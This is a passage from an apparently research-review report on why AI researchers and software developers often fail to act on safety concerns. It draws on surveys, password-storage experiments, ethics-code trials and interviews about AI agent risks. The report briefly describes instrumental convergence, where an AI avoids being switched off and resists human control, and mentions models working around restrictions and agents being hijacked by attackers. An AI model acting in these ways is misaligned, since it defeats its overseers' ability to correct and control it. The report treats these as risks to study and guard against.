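Low response rates are normal for large surveys of scientists. They don't bias the results if the people who answer think like the people who don't, but if the two groups differ, the error could be huge. Suppose 15% of researchers answer and 38% of those give extinction at least a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the researchers who didn't answer would have said the same, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone can't rule them out.

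Grace and colleagues took self-selection more seriously than most survey teams do. They paid people to take part, which attracts some who have no interest in the subject, and their invitation said little about the survey's content. They also compared respondents with nonrespondents and found no differences that would change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which is evidence against the sample being mostly activists. The UCL survey did not pay participants, and O'Donovan and colleagues say that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

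Neither survey specifically sampled the people who build frontier models. UCL drew its sample from researchers with papers on a public repository, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% includes government and public-sector staff as well as company staff. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. But "industry" includes any company whose staff publish research, and an engineer who works mainly on unpublished training code at a frontier company may never have been invited.

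### Worried people who expect AI to turn out well

Many researchers who see serious risks still think AI is worth building. Of UCL's respondents, 54% said its benefits exceed its risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by their view of risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public.

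For someone in that group, continuing to work on AI is consistent with their stated beliefs. Whether they are wrong to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe on everyone else's behalf is an ethical question, separate from whether they act on their concern. But their beliefs do seem to call for more effort on making AI safe. The AI Impacts survey gave respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

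In the same survey, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Researchers can consistently want society to fund more safety research and judge their own projects just as worthwhile. Perhaps the respondents thought the problem too hard to make progress on yet, or better suited to other people's skills. Even in survey answers, where deadlines and managers aren't a factor, agreeing that a problem is important seems to make researchers only slightly more inclined to work on it.

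Researchers also worry a good deal about what other people will do with AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers to UCL's open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. If a researcher's main worry is that criminals will use AI for fraud, or that managers will trust it blindly, the obvious remedies are policing and user training. Developers can still help, for example by building filters or making a product's limits plain, but such a worry gives them less reason to change their own work than a worry about faulty models would. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. They also found evidence against it, since two-thirds of respondents thought that the creators of an AI system should answer for the effects of its use.

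Believing in more powerful AI doesn't reliably make researchers more cautious. About half of the respondents to UCL's survey thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are differences between groups, so the 5% who worried may not be the same people who wanted fast development. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects researchers to slow down once they are convinced of AI's power.

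### Familiarity with the arguments

Some researchers may not act on catastrophic risk because they have only a vague idea of how it would come about. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a concept from AI safety research. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, because those aims help with almost any goal. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to resist human control.

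The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but worried people may also go looking for the arguments, and those who find the subject silly may stop reading early. A survey taken once can't separate these explanations. Some people may also understand a concept without recognising its name. For example, an engineer who has watched a model work around a restriction to finish a task may have grasped much of the idea. Still, the result fits the awareness barrier described earlier. A person who agrees that catastrophe deserves concern but can't say how it would happen will have trouble choosing a test that would give warning of it.

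Field also took part in a study of people who know one of these risks well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it might happen, how dangerous it would be, and whether it would lead to an explosive rise in capability.

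The interviewers chose researchers who worked at frontier AI companies or had published on recursive improvement at a leading venue. That is a sensible way to learn how well-informed people reason, but the result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to 80% of the field, because people who write papers on a subject tend to think it matters.

These interviews are more informative than the large surveys about how concern relates to practice, because the risk is so close to the interviewees' own work. Looking back on them in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at the top companies worry about automating their own job above all others, and that making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at those companies. The companies are therefore pursuing what some of their researchers fear most. The gap between concern and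 practice here is between the researchers and their employers. To show that any of the 25 interviewees acts against their own stated concern, we would also need to know what each one works on and could refuse to work on.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Surveys of researchers are weak evidence about downstream developers, who build most of the AI products people use. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a 2025 study, Gao and colleagues interviewed some of these developers, surveyed 86 practitioners and analysed 874 reports of AI incidents. They concluded that developers are well aware of safety concerns but that their practices often fall short, especially early on, when they prepare for a project and choose a model. They attribute this to a lack of concrete guidelines, poor documentation and gaps in developers' knowledge. These are mostly obstacles to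 acting on safety concerns rather than signs that developers don't care.

In the survey, up to 97% of respondents rated safety matters "very" or "extremely" important. Respondents also rated their own practice on a four-point scale, with averages from about 2.9 to 3.25. Subtracting one figure from the other can't measure a gap between concern and practice, because the first is a share of people and the second is an average score.

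The averages limit how large the gap could be, but they don't determine its size. Suppose the four answers score 1 to 4, and anyone who answers 3 or 4 counts as following the practice. An average of 3.25 could mean that everyone follows it, with three-quarters answering 3 and a quarter answering 4. It could also mean that only 62.5% do, if they all answer 4 and everyone else answers 2. At an average of 2.9, the share could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Compared with the 97% who call safety very important, the shortfall could be anywhere from zero to 52 percentage points.

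The practice scores are probably too high. Few people would tell an AI safety researcher that they skip safety work, and a developer who tests a product once before launch may give the same score as a colleague who tests every change. The importance ratings have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because calling safety important takes no effort. If the answers are honest, though, most of these developers do a fair amount of safety work, even on the lowest-scoring practices, and the "rarely" in this report's title would be wrong for them. With only 86 respondents, a difference of one or two tenths of a point between two practices could easily be chance.

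The incident reports show what kinds of harm AI products have caused, without relying on what developers say about themselves. They aren't enough to estimate how often concern fails to prevent harm, because nobody reports the incidents that careful developers avoided, and news stories about faulty chatbots seldom mention whether anyone on the team had been worried.

### Using a tool without trusting it

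Surveys of AI coding tools provide the best-known evidence of developers acting against their own doubts. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which drew more than 49,000 responses, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output, while 33% trusted it and only about 3% trusted it highly. The most common frustration, which 66% reported, was answers that are almost right.

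Using a tool one distrusts can be sensible. Many people use a translation app for a menu but wouldn't use it for a contract. A programmer who expects mistakes can ask for a first draft, then read and test it because of that distrust. The worrying group would be the programmers who trust the output and skip the checks. It matters whether distrustful programmers check more than trusting ones do, but the percentages for use and trust don't measure this.

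An "almost right" answer is also hard to check. Code that works in ordinary cases but fails in a rare one may get past a quick review, whereas code that fails immediately is easy to spot. A programmer may know that the tool makes such mistakes and still miss a particular one. This has more to do with ability than motivation, though some would call it a gap between concern and practice.

Distrust of accuracy is also narrower than concern about AI risk. A programmer may distrust a tool because it wastes time, without thinking about harm to others. The survey also dates from mid-2025, when many programmers still used AI mainly to suggest code or answer questions. An agent that runs commands can do damage before anyone reads its output, so checking afterwards is a weaker precaution than it was. Usage records from these tools are a better guide than the survey to whether people review what agents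 do.

### Matching a person's answers to that person's work

Respondents may also understate or overstate their concern. An employee of a frontier AI company might understate it out of loyalty or to avoid admitting to doing something harmful, but might overstate it if colleagues often talk about extinction. In the UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may know something that outsiders don't, the job may have shaped their opinion, or people with that opinion may be more likely to take such jobs. Anonymity reduces embarrassment in front of others but does little to prevent self-deception.

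A larger problem is that none of the surveys of researchers matched a person's answers to that person's work, so even honest answers can't show whether concern affects what people build. Suppose two companies each have 100 engineers, of whom 40 say they are seriously worried about misuse and 20 add a test for it. In the first company, all 20 are among the worried, so half of the worried engineers add a test and none of the others do. In the second, 8 of the 20 are worried and 12 are not, so 20% of each group adds a test and worry makes no difference. Someone who saw only the survey totals and the number of tests in the code couldn't tell the two companies apart, because both would have 40% worried and 20 tests.

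Wu and colleagues came closer than most to linking concern with practice, because they compared each coding-agent user's worries with the safeguards that user reported. This avoids the problem of comparing totals across respondents, but it still relies on people to describe their own habits. Researchers also need a record of what each respondent did. They could ask volunteers for access to their code and settings along with their opinions, although the people who agree may be the more careful ones. Or they could give developers a task with a built-in risk, change one thing about the task for half of them, and compare what the two groups write.

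## Experiments on what makes developers act

Security researchers have run many experiments of this kind. In the longest series, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, gave developers the same small job, building the sign-up function of a social network, and asked only some of them to store users' passwords securely. Passwords make a good test because few developers would deny that they need protection, good methods are free, and anyone who knows what to look for can tell from the finished code whether the developer used one.

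A website has to recognise a password without keeping a copy that a thief could use. It usually does this with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that is impractical to reverse. The site stores the string, then hashes what the user types at each login and compares the two. Someone who steals the database can still hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches, so the developer needs two further protections. The first is a salt, a random string added to each password before hashing, so that users with the same password get different hashes and precomputed tables of hashes are useless. The second is a hash function that is slow or needs a lot of memory, which limits how fast a thief can guess. Ready-made functions such as bcrypt provide both protections in a few lines of code.

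Developers who don't know this often choose something that only looks secure. Base64 just rewrites data in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. Anyone who finds the key can reverse encryption. MD5 is a hash function, but it is old and very fast, so attackers can test many guesses quickly. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with 6 meeting the industry standard, and also counted how many developers hashed the passwords at all. That count includes people who used MD5, so it overstates how many stored passwords securely.

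### Asking for security

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues first studied 40 computer science students, 20 in 2017 and 20 in 2018. They asked half of the students to store passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about how easy a programming interface is to use. Of the 20 students who were asked, 12 stored passwords securely. None of the other 20 did, and only two of them tried.

In an earlier study, 15 of the 28 students who didn't store passwords securely said afterwards that they would have done so for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019) posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online. They excluded one from the statistics because he guessed that the job was research. Of the 21 freelancers who were asked to store passwords securely, 13 hashed them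 in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. The gap is 43 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 70.

Believing that the job was real made little difference. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that when the researchers later repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was a study, the freelancers behaved much the same.

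Many of the freelancers who weren't asked for security knew how to do better. When someone submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the "start-up" sent a short message asking for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who got this message, 12 then hashed the passwords. One produced an industry-standard solution in four minutes. Ten freelancers said that a client who wants security should put it in the task description, and one asked for another €20 to add it. They seem to have treated security as an optional extra that the client had to request, much as the practitioners in the *Privy* study left privacy to the privacy experts.

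The request made others try, but they didn't know how to meet it. Of the 21 freelancers who received the request at the start, only five met the industry standard in their first submission, compared with two of the 21 who weren't asked. Some of the rest used MD5, and some used Base64 or encryption, which didn't count as secure at all. One freelancer said Base64 was very hard to decrypt.

Higher pay had a less certain effect. The researchers offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, though everyone eventually received €200. In their first submission, 6 of the 20 offered €100 hashed the passwords, as did 11 of the 22 offered €200. That difference of 20 percentage points could easily be luck in groups this small, but the experiment doesn't show that pay is irrelevant either. Pay also affected whether freelancers took the job. When the description mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted the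 €100 offer and 14 of 20 accepted the €200 offer, so a client who wants security but offers little money may find fewer takers.

Company employees did better than students or freelancers. In *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), Naiakshina describes a version of the experiment with 36 professional developers from various firms. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings, but those who received the request still did significantly better than those who didn't. The developers knew they were taking part in research, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more careful than their colleagues.

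The freelancers' questionnaire answers also show why self-reports deserve the low rank they got earlier. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had just sent the researchers an insecure solution.

### When developers have AI assistants

An AI assistant could make the request unnecessary by suggesting secure code to people who hadn't thought of it. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving the same password task to 80 freelancers, split into four groups of 20. One group received no special instruction, another had to use an AI tool of their choice, a third had to store passwords securely, and the last had to do both. The groups that weren't required to use AI were still free to use it.

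Six of the 40 freelancers who were not asked for security hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 30 of the 40 who were asked. Security scores averaged 1.3 out of 7 with neither instruction, 0.3 with the instruction to use AI, 4.0 with the security request, and 3.3 with both. The difference between the first two could be chance. Having an assistant did not make developers think of security, but it may have helped those who were already trying to write secure code. Among developers given both instructions, those who used AI scored significantly higher than those who did not. However, the developers chose whether to comply, so those who used AI may have been more conscientious to begin with.

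The same study gives a good estimate of how many people only needed to be asked. In the two groups without a security instruction, 32 of the 40 freelancers first stored passwords in plain text. The researchers then sent each of them one message asking for secure storage, after which 28 hashed the passwords and 16 met the industry standard. Most of the 32, then, were able to make storage more secure and willing to put in the effort when asked.

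The experiment also provides a direct check on what developers say they would have done. Of the 40 freelancers who received the request at the start, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. But only six of the 40 who did not receive it at the start stored passwords securely. Because the groups were assigned at random, the first group would probably have done about the same without the request.

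Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory in 2023. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and used every suggestion in the answer except the recommendation to use bcrypt. Two others, who had instructions to store passwords securely, abandoned bcrypt when they thought or found that it needed an external library, and asked ChatGPT for something simpler. One of the replacements had no salt. Fourteen of the 21 said they did not trust AI's security advice, but only two checked every piece of code before using it.

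These participants mostly used the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. Today's coding agents are far more capable and can write a whole feature themselves, so they may well hash passwords without being asked. However, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid Gemini brought no significant security benefit over free Gemini. The 159 developers built a system with user accounts, using one of those versions or no AI. All of them were told to consider security, so the experiment compares how well the tools helped people who were already supposed to be careful.

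### Changing the tool or the information

In the student studies, half the participants used Spring, a programming framework with ready-made functions for secure password storage, and the others used a framework without them. Among students who tried to store passwords securely and succeeded, Spring clearly helped. All but one of its users scored 6, while users of the other framework scored between 2 and 6. But none of the students who weren't asked for secure storage turned on Spring's protection. It was opt-in, so it helped only people who were already looking for it. Automatic protection would have reached the others too, and the better evidence on such changes comes from real products rather than laboratories.

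In another experiment, Yasemin Acar and colleagues varied what developers could read while completing four tasks for mobile apps, such as storing data and setting permissions. According to a summary by Naiakshina and colleagues, those who used the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. The effect of copying depends on whether the first example a developer finds is a good one. Every student who stored passwords securely in the Bonn experiments had copied the code from somewhere. Of 16 freelancers whose code the researchers could trace to the internet, four had copied bcrypt, which is suitable for storing passwords, and six had copied MD5, which is not.

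Acar's team also compared five Python encryption libraries, with 256 participants from the code-sharing site GitHub. They concluded that developers need accessible documentation with secure, easy-to-use examples. Developers can still make mistakes with a simple library if its manual doesn't show how to do what they need. In a separate study of 307 GitHub users, 162 stored login details securely, and more experienced programmers did better. The Bonn researchers found no such link among students or freelancers, though their samples were much smaller.

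A library can also warn developers at the moment they make a mistake. Peter Gorski and colleagues tested this with 53 GitHub users, who wrote code to encrypt data and to create and store keys. Some used an ordinary Python library, and others a version that displayed a warning and advice when they chose an insecure option. Of the participants who saw the warning, 73% improved their insecure code. The warning and advice appeared while they were still working on the relevant line, which addressed both awareness and ability.

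Warnings about AI suggestions seem to have no effect on a similar share of people. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave some of 76 freelancers a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to recommend MD5. Of those who received a notice that its recommendations were insecure, 32% accepted weak suggestions anyway. They mistakenly thought the suggestions were secure, and often expressed confidence in their choice.

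### Reminding developers of their ethics

Requests and warnings concern one particular act. Many organisations instead appeal to developers' values in general, for example through a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had one since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it affects decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and say what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to take company code home on a personal drive to finish work. About half saw the code of ethics and were told that it was the backbone of the company's culture, while the rest were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

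The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The experiment was too small to show that such codes are useless, though the result is often used to argue that they are. Among the professionals, 49 saw the code and 56 didn't. When opinion on a scenario is evenly split, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 19 percentage points between groups of that size. For the two student groups, of 29 and 34, the figure is about 25 points. The experiment would therefore probably have missed an effect even if the code changed the decisions of one person in ten.

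In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 50% of the others. The researchers were right to use a stricter test before treating such a difference as an effect, because they ran 22 comparisons, 11 for each sample, and about one would cross the usual threshold by luck. Other scenarios left almost no room for improvement. In one, only 6 of the 56 professionals in the comparison group said they would take the code home.

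The experiment can rule out an effect as large as the one in the password studies, at least for scenarios on which people disagreed. In those studies, a request for secure storage raised the share of participants who hashed passwords by 43 to 60 points, and an effect of that size would have been obvious here. The comparison is rough, because McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The experiments on intentions described earlier suggest that real behaviour would usually change even less. The experiment also can't show what happens when a company says nothing about ethics, since all participants were told that the company had high standards.

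A more encouraging side result came from a scenario resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. This doesn't prove that the story influenced them, since people who follow such news may be more cautious anyway, but it suggests trying a concrete case instead of a list of principles.

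### Stories about harm from the developer's own product

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried something close to this with people who build AI. RAI, or responsible AI, is what companies usually call their work on fairness, privacy and safety in AI products. The researchers began at an unnamed technology organisation that already had an RAI team, templates, training and personal coaching. From April to November 2023, they sat in on three meetings of that team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a team member and a data scientist. They also held interviews and informal conversations. Altogether they collected about 22 hours of observation and more than 50 pages of notes.

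The data scientists mostly ignored the effort. In the project meetings, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped a design template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

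The organisation provided plenty of guidance, so a shortage of it doesn't seem to be the problem. Nahar and colleagues suspect that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led people to see responsible AI as a narrow subject, which they could dismiss if their product didn't involve either. The researchers observed only meetings and working sessions at one organisation, so they may have missed conversations at people's desks. They were also not allowed to record, which leaves more room for their own interpretation.

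The researchers then built a tool that writes stories about harm the user's own product could cause. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it. The tool uses a language model to generate many stories covering different kinds of harm and different people, then picks ones that are surprising, concrete and severe. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model for ordinary harm stories of about the same length.

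The trial included 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine learning models and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant completed two parts of a Microsoft assessment form about a system they had worked on, listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. Participants saw no stories during the first part. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either ordinary stories or vivid ones.

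| | First part, no stories | Second part, with stories | New categories of harm in the second part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group with ordinary stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 per person |
| Group with vivid stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 per person |

Vivid stories increased the time people spent identifying harms, but the paper's measurements show a smaller effect than the tenfold increase claimed in its introduction. The group that saw these stories spent roughly three times as long in the second part of the experiment as in the first. That ratio slightly overstates the effect, because this group happened to be quicker in the first part. In the second part, it spent twice as long as the group that saw ordinary stories, which is still a large difference for a change that takes so little effort.

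Participants spent some of the extra time on the stories themselves, and one took 31 minutes to work through five of them. The count of new categories also has a weakness. The researchers used the same classification of harms to generate the stories and to sort the answers, so a participant could get credit for a new category by repeating a story's theme. However, everyone who tried to copy stories directly into the form was in the group given ordinary stories.

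The participants' remarks suggest that at least some of them thought harder. One, who worked on AI that generates code, first said he didn't really believe in responsible AI, and spent two minutes on the first part without listing a harm. After reading the vivid stories, he called them implausible, but then conceded that his system could work worse for code written by people who don't use English. The five participants who already championed responsible AI gained little from the stories.

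None of this shows that anyone built a safer product. The trial measured an hour of reflection, with a researcher listening while participants thought aloud, and nobody inspected their later code. Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants and got nine replies. Six came from people who had seen vivid stories and described changes such as stricter checks on training data and more diverse data collection. The three replies from the other group were vaguer. People who had changed something were probably more likely to answer, and those who answered were describing their own conduct to the researchers who had encouraged it.

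Choosing stories for their severity and surprise could also draw a team's limited time to a dramatic but unlikely harm and away from a dull and common one. The researchers rated the vivid stories slightly less relevant than the ordinary ones (89% against 98%), partly because some were too dramatic.

Prompts inside everyday software are less dramatic and easier to repeat. Avinash Bhat and colleagues built an extension for a popular data science program that nudges people to complete a model card, including its ethics section. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for and where it may fail. Nahar and colleagues doubt that such prompts keep working, citing research in which nudges increased people's first actions without lasting changes in behaviour, and sometimes reduced follow-through. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a study of whether writing a specification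 first leads to safer password storage, also raises the worry that constant reminders about security will tire developers out. The experiment Anthropic commissioned gives some support to this worry, because attention fell steeply among testers who had already answered 50 permission requests.

### What transfers to AI work

| What the researchers did | What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
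| Showed a code of ethics | Answers to imagined dilemmas | No detectable difference |
| Showed vivid harm stories instead of ordinary ones | Time spent listing harms | Twice as long |
| Asked for secure storage | Passwords hashed in the first submission | Up from 0% to 60%, 19% to 62% and 15% to 75% |
| Offered an opt-in secure function | Use of it by unasked students | None |
| Added a warning and advice to a library | Insecure code improved afterwards | 73% of those who saw the warning |

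The evidence is strongest for asking developers to do a specific thing. This worked with students, freelancers and company employees, with and without AI assistants, and the researchers judged the code itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the groups were small. Warnings also changed code, but the 73% is a before-and-after figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the gains from asking. The experiments on codes of ethics and vivid stories measured participants' words and the time they spent, not their code, so the effect of codes and stories on engineering is harder to judge.

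The password studies changed developers' behaviour within hours by changing what the job included, without raising anyone's concern about security in general. A safeguard missing from an AI product is therefore weak evidence that its developers don't care, since it may mean only that nobody put the safeguard in the requirements. Likewise, a manager who hears that everyone on the team takes safety seriously shouldn't assume that anyone has run the malicious-software test.

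But password storage is an unusually easy problem. It has an accepted solution that takes minutes to add, and an expert can check it by reading a few lines of code. A team asked to make sure an AI agent never misuses its access has no such solution. It may add something that only looks protective, such as a sentence in the prompt telling the agent not to misuse its access, much as some freelancers chose Base64 for passwords. For such risks, a request would have to name a particular test or permission limit, and someone would have to check the result. Even for passwords, about half of the freelancers who in 2024 received a request naming only the goal fell short of the industry standard at first.

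The tasks were also short, and each developer worked alone for a client who wanted the safeguard and was willing to wait for it. On a real AI product, a safeguard may delay the launch, weaken the product or need another team's cooperation, and the person who would have to ask for it is often the manager responsible for the deadline. The experiments give good reason to think that many developers would do safety work if their managers asked, but they provide no evidence about how to get managers to ask.

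## Interviews and observation inside development teams

Researchers have to look inside companies to learn whether managers ask for safety work and what happens when they do. Some have interviewed developers about the products they were building, and a few have taken jobs alongside them. The IBM interviews by Lee and colleagues are the most detailed recent study of how teams handle the risks of AI agents.

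Each of the 35 developers filled in a questionnaire about which risks applied to their own product. In the interview, they ranked five of those risks, which the researchers had picked at random, and explained the order. They then drew a diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the team's controls in between. The diagram makes it harder to answer in generalities, since a cause with no control next to it is easy to see.

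A risk moved up a developer's list when it threatened the product. Fourteen developers talked about how well the agent did its task, 13 about whether people would use it, and 12 about failures after release. Eleven mentioned the penalties for breaking laws such as the EU's data protection rules, and nine mentioned clients' worries or current business goals. They also gave reasons why risks go unaddressed:

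| Reason | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards are costly to build and maintain | 22 |
| The risk belongs to another team or role | 15 |
| Safeguards make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| Other business priorities come first | 10 |
| There isn't enough time | 9 |
| Safeguards make the agent more expensive to run | 6 |
| Another team has different priorities | 6 |

These numbers count the people who mentioned a subject, and a developer who never mentioned deadlines may still have had them. The reasons also overlap, because a safeguard that takes a lot of work to build leaves less time for something else. Still, engineering effort came up far more often than anything else. Developers had to add controls to the agent's prompts, memory and access to tools, and then keep updating those controls as attackers found new tricks.

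Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of their agents, so the average developer may do less about risk than these participants did. An internal committee reviewed the study before it went ahead, and the three people who sorted the transcripts into themes worked for IBM at the time. That could have softened the findings, although researchers from outside the company helped develop the themes, and some of the quotations are unflattering. One developer called their own safeguard, a disclaimer, "a crappy solution". The reasons might also rank differently elsewhere, because several of these agents served banks or other business clients, who may ask harder questions about data than users of a free app would.

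### Safer agents that do less

The freedom to choose between tools and handle requests nobody planned for makes an agent both useful and risky, so safeguards often make it less useful. One IBM developer said their agent would never combine a confidential sales database with Google Search. This restriction keeps the agent from typing a client's secrets into a search engine, but it would also keep it from, for example, checking the news about a client before a sales call.

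Limiting how much an agent attempts has a similar effect. If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the result, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a three-step task about 86%. A developer can make an agent much more reliable by giving it smaller jobs, which is roughly what five of the developers did. Seven others had a person confirm or revise the agent's actions. This lets the agent attempt more, but it works only if the user stays at the keyboard and reads each request.

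One team replaced a keyword search tool with an agent that turned users' questions into searches of Jira, a program for tracking software tasks. The agent could handle more kinds of question, but the developer noticed that it might not give the same answer to the same question twice. The team eventually rebuilt it as a "predefined workflow", giving up much of the adaptability that had been the reason for building it. The team also added a second agent to check that the first one's explanations matched the steps it recommended, but this checker had too little data from the team's field and sometimes couldn't determine whether they matched. Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, partly because many of the controls were also language models.

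Another developer found during testing that an attacker could hijack the team's agent and take complete control of the computer it ran on. Yet in the ranking exercise, the same developer put the chance of attackers exploiting misplaced trust in the agent last of five, because it was for much later in the team's plans. A low ranking doesn't prove that a team did nothing about a risk, and other developers gave different reasons for theirs. Some thought they had already dealt with the risks they ranked low, and one no longer worried much about agents calling the wrong functions because larger models seldom did so.

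But safeguards don't always make a product worse. One developer added points during long tasks where users could correct the agent, which also saved them from waiting an hour to find out it had gone wrong. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One interviewee often met product teams who feared that making a model fairer would make it less accurate, but the interviewee hadn't seen this happen. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, also heard of ill-informed decisions about performance in 26 interviews with people doing responsible AI work. Some of the 12 IBM developers who mentioned worse performance had probably measured it, but others may have assumed it.

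### Knowing about a flaw and looking for it

Developers can know about a kind of flaw and still not look for it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them write code with Google's Gemini assistant. The engineers chose between building a feature that let users update a profile, setting up a new project, and fixing a bug that mixed up different users' files. Each task involved security issues that the instructions didn't mention.

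None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first prompt, though they had just been talking about security. (One passage in the paper puts the number at 12.) Only two found problems beyond those pointed out in the task. One saw that the assistant's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile, because it accepted whatever user number came with the request. The other fixed the file bug and then took seconds to ask the assistant whether any security concerns remained, which nobody else did. The answer included a kind of attack that the engineer hadn't thought of.

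Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. Some engineers described themselves in ways that fit this, including one who admitted to becoming lazy and no longer reading code line by line. But the researchers didn't watch the same engineers work without an assistant, so they can't show that this shift happened. In the password experiments, most developers left security out unless somebody asked for it, with or without AI, and these engineers may never have been more careful. They also had nothing at stake, and one said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his real job. The better supported finding is that engineers who could name common flaws in the interview didn't use that knowledge shortly afterwards.

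*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) describes interviews with 40 developers. They had some authority to change systems on ethical grounds, but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. For example, choosing what a model should optimise can look like a purely technical step.

Teams can get better at noticing problems, though an instruction from management may not be enough. For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (2021), Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues placed a doctoral student in a software company for eight months as a working engineer. Two months before the student arrived, management had told the team to adopt a secure development process. For the first three months of the fieldwork, this mostly meant that two engineers worked through security checklists on their own, outside the team's normal plan. One of them said nothing seemed to result from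 this work.

Things changed when this engineer, who had a background in security, started to map how someone might attack the team's own products. The whole team then met to score how dangerous each flaw was. Everyone scored each flaw separately, and anyone whose score differed from the rest had to explain why. In one meeting an engineer tried to give in and move on, but the lead engineer insisted on hearing the reason. Engineers later began to raise security problems unprompted, even in another team's product. One added checks on what users could type in, and remarked that this wasn't a priority for management but didn't take much work.

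The company had a manager's request from the start, so the request alone doesn't explain the change. The meetings added a connection to code that the engineers worked on every day. The student found one of the first flaws and helped build demonstration attacks that persuaded the others, so a team without an extra security-minded colleague might have changed less.

### Risks that belong to another team

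A developer who notices a risk may not feel responsible for it. One of the IBM developers, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said that regulations made mistakes intolerable. But the developer promised only to make the agent as reproducible as possible, and said any remaining errors were the organisation's responsibility.

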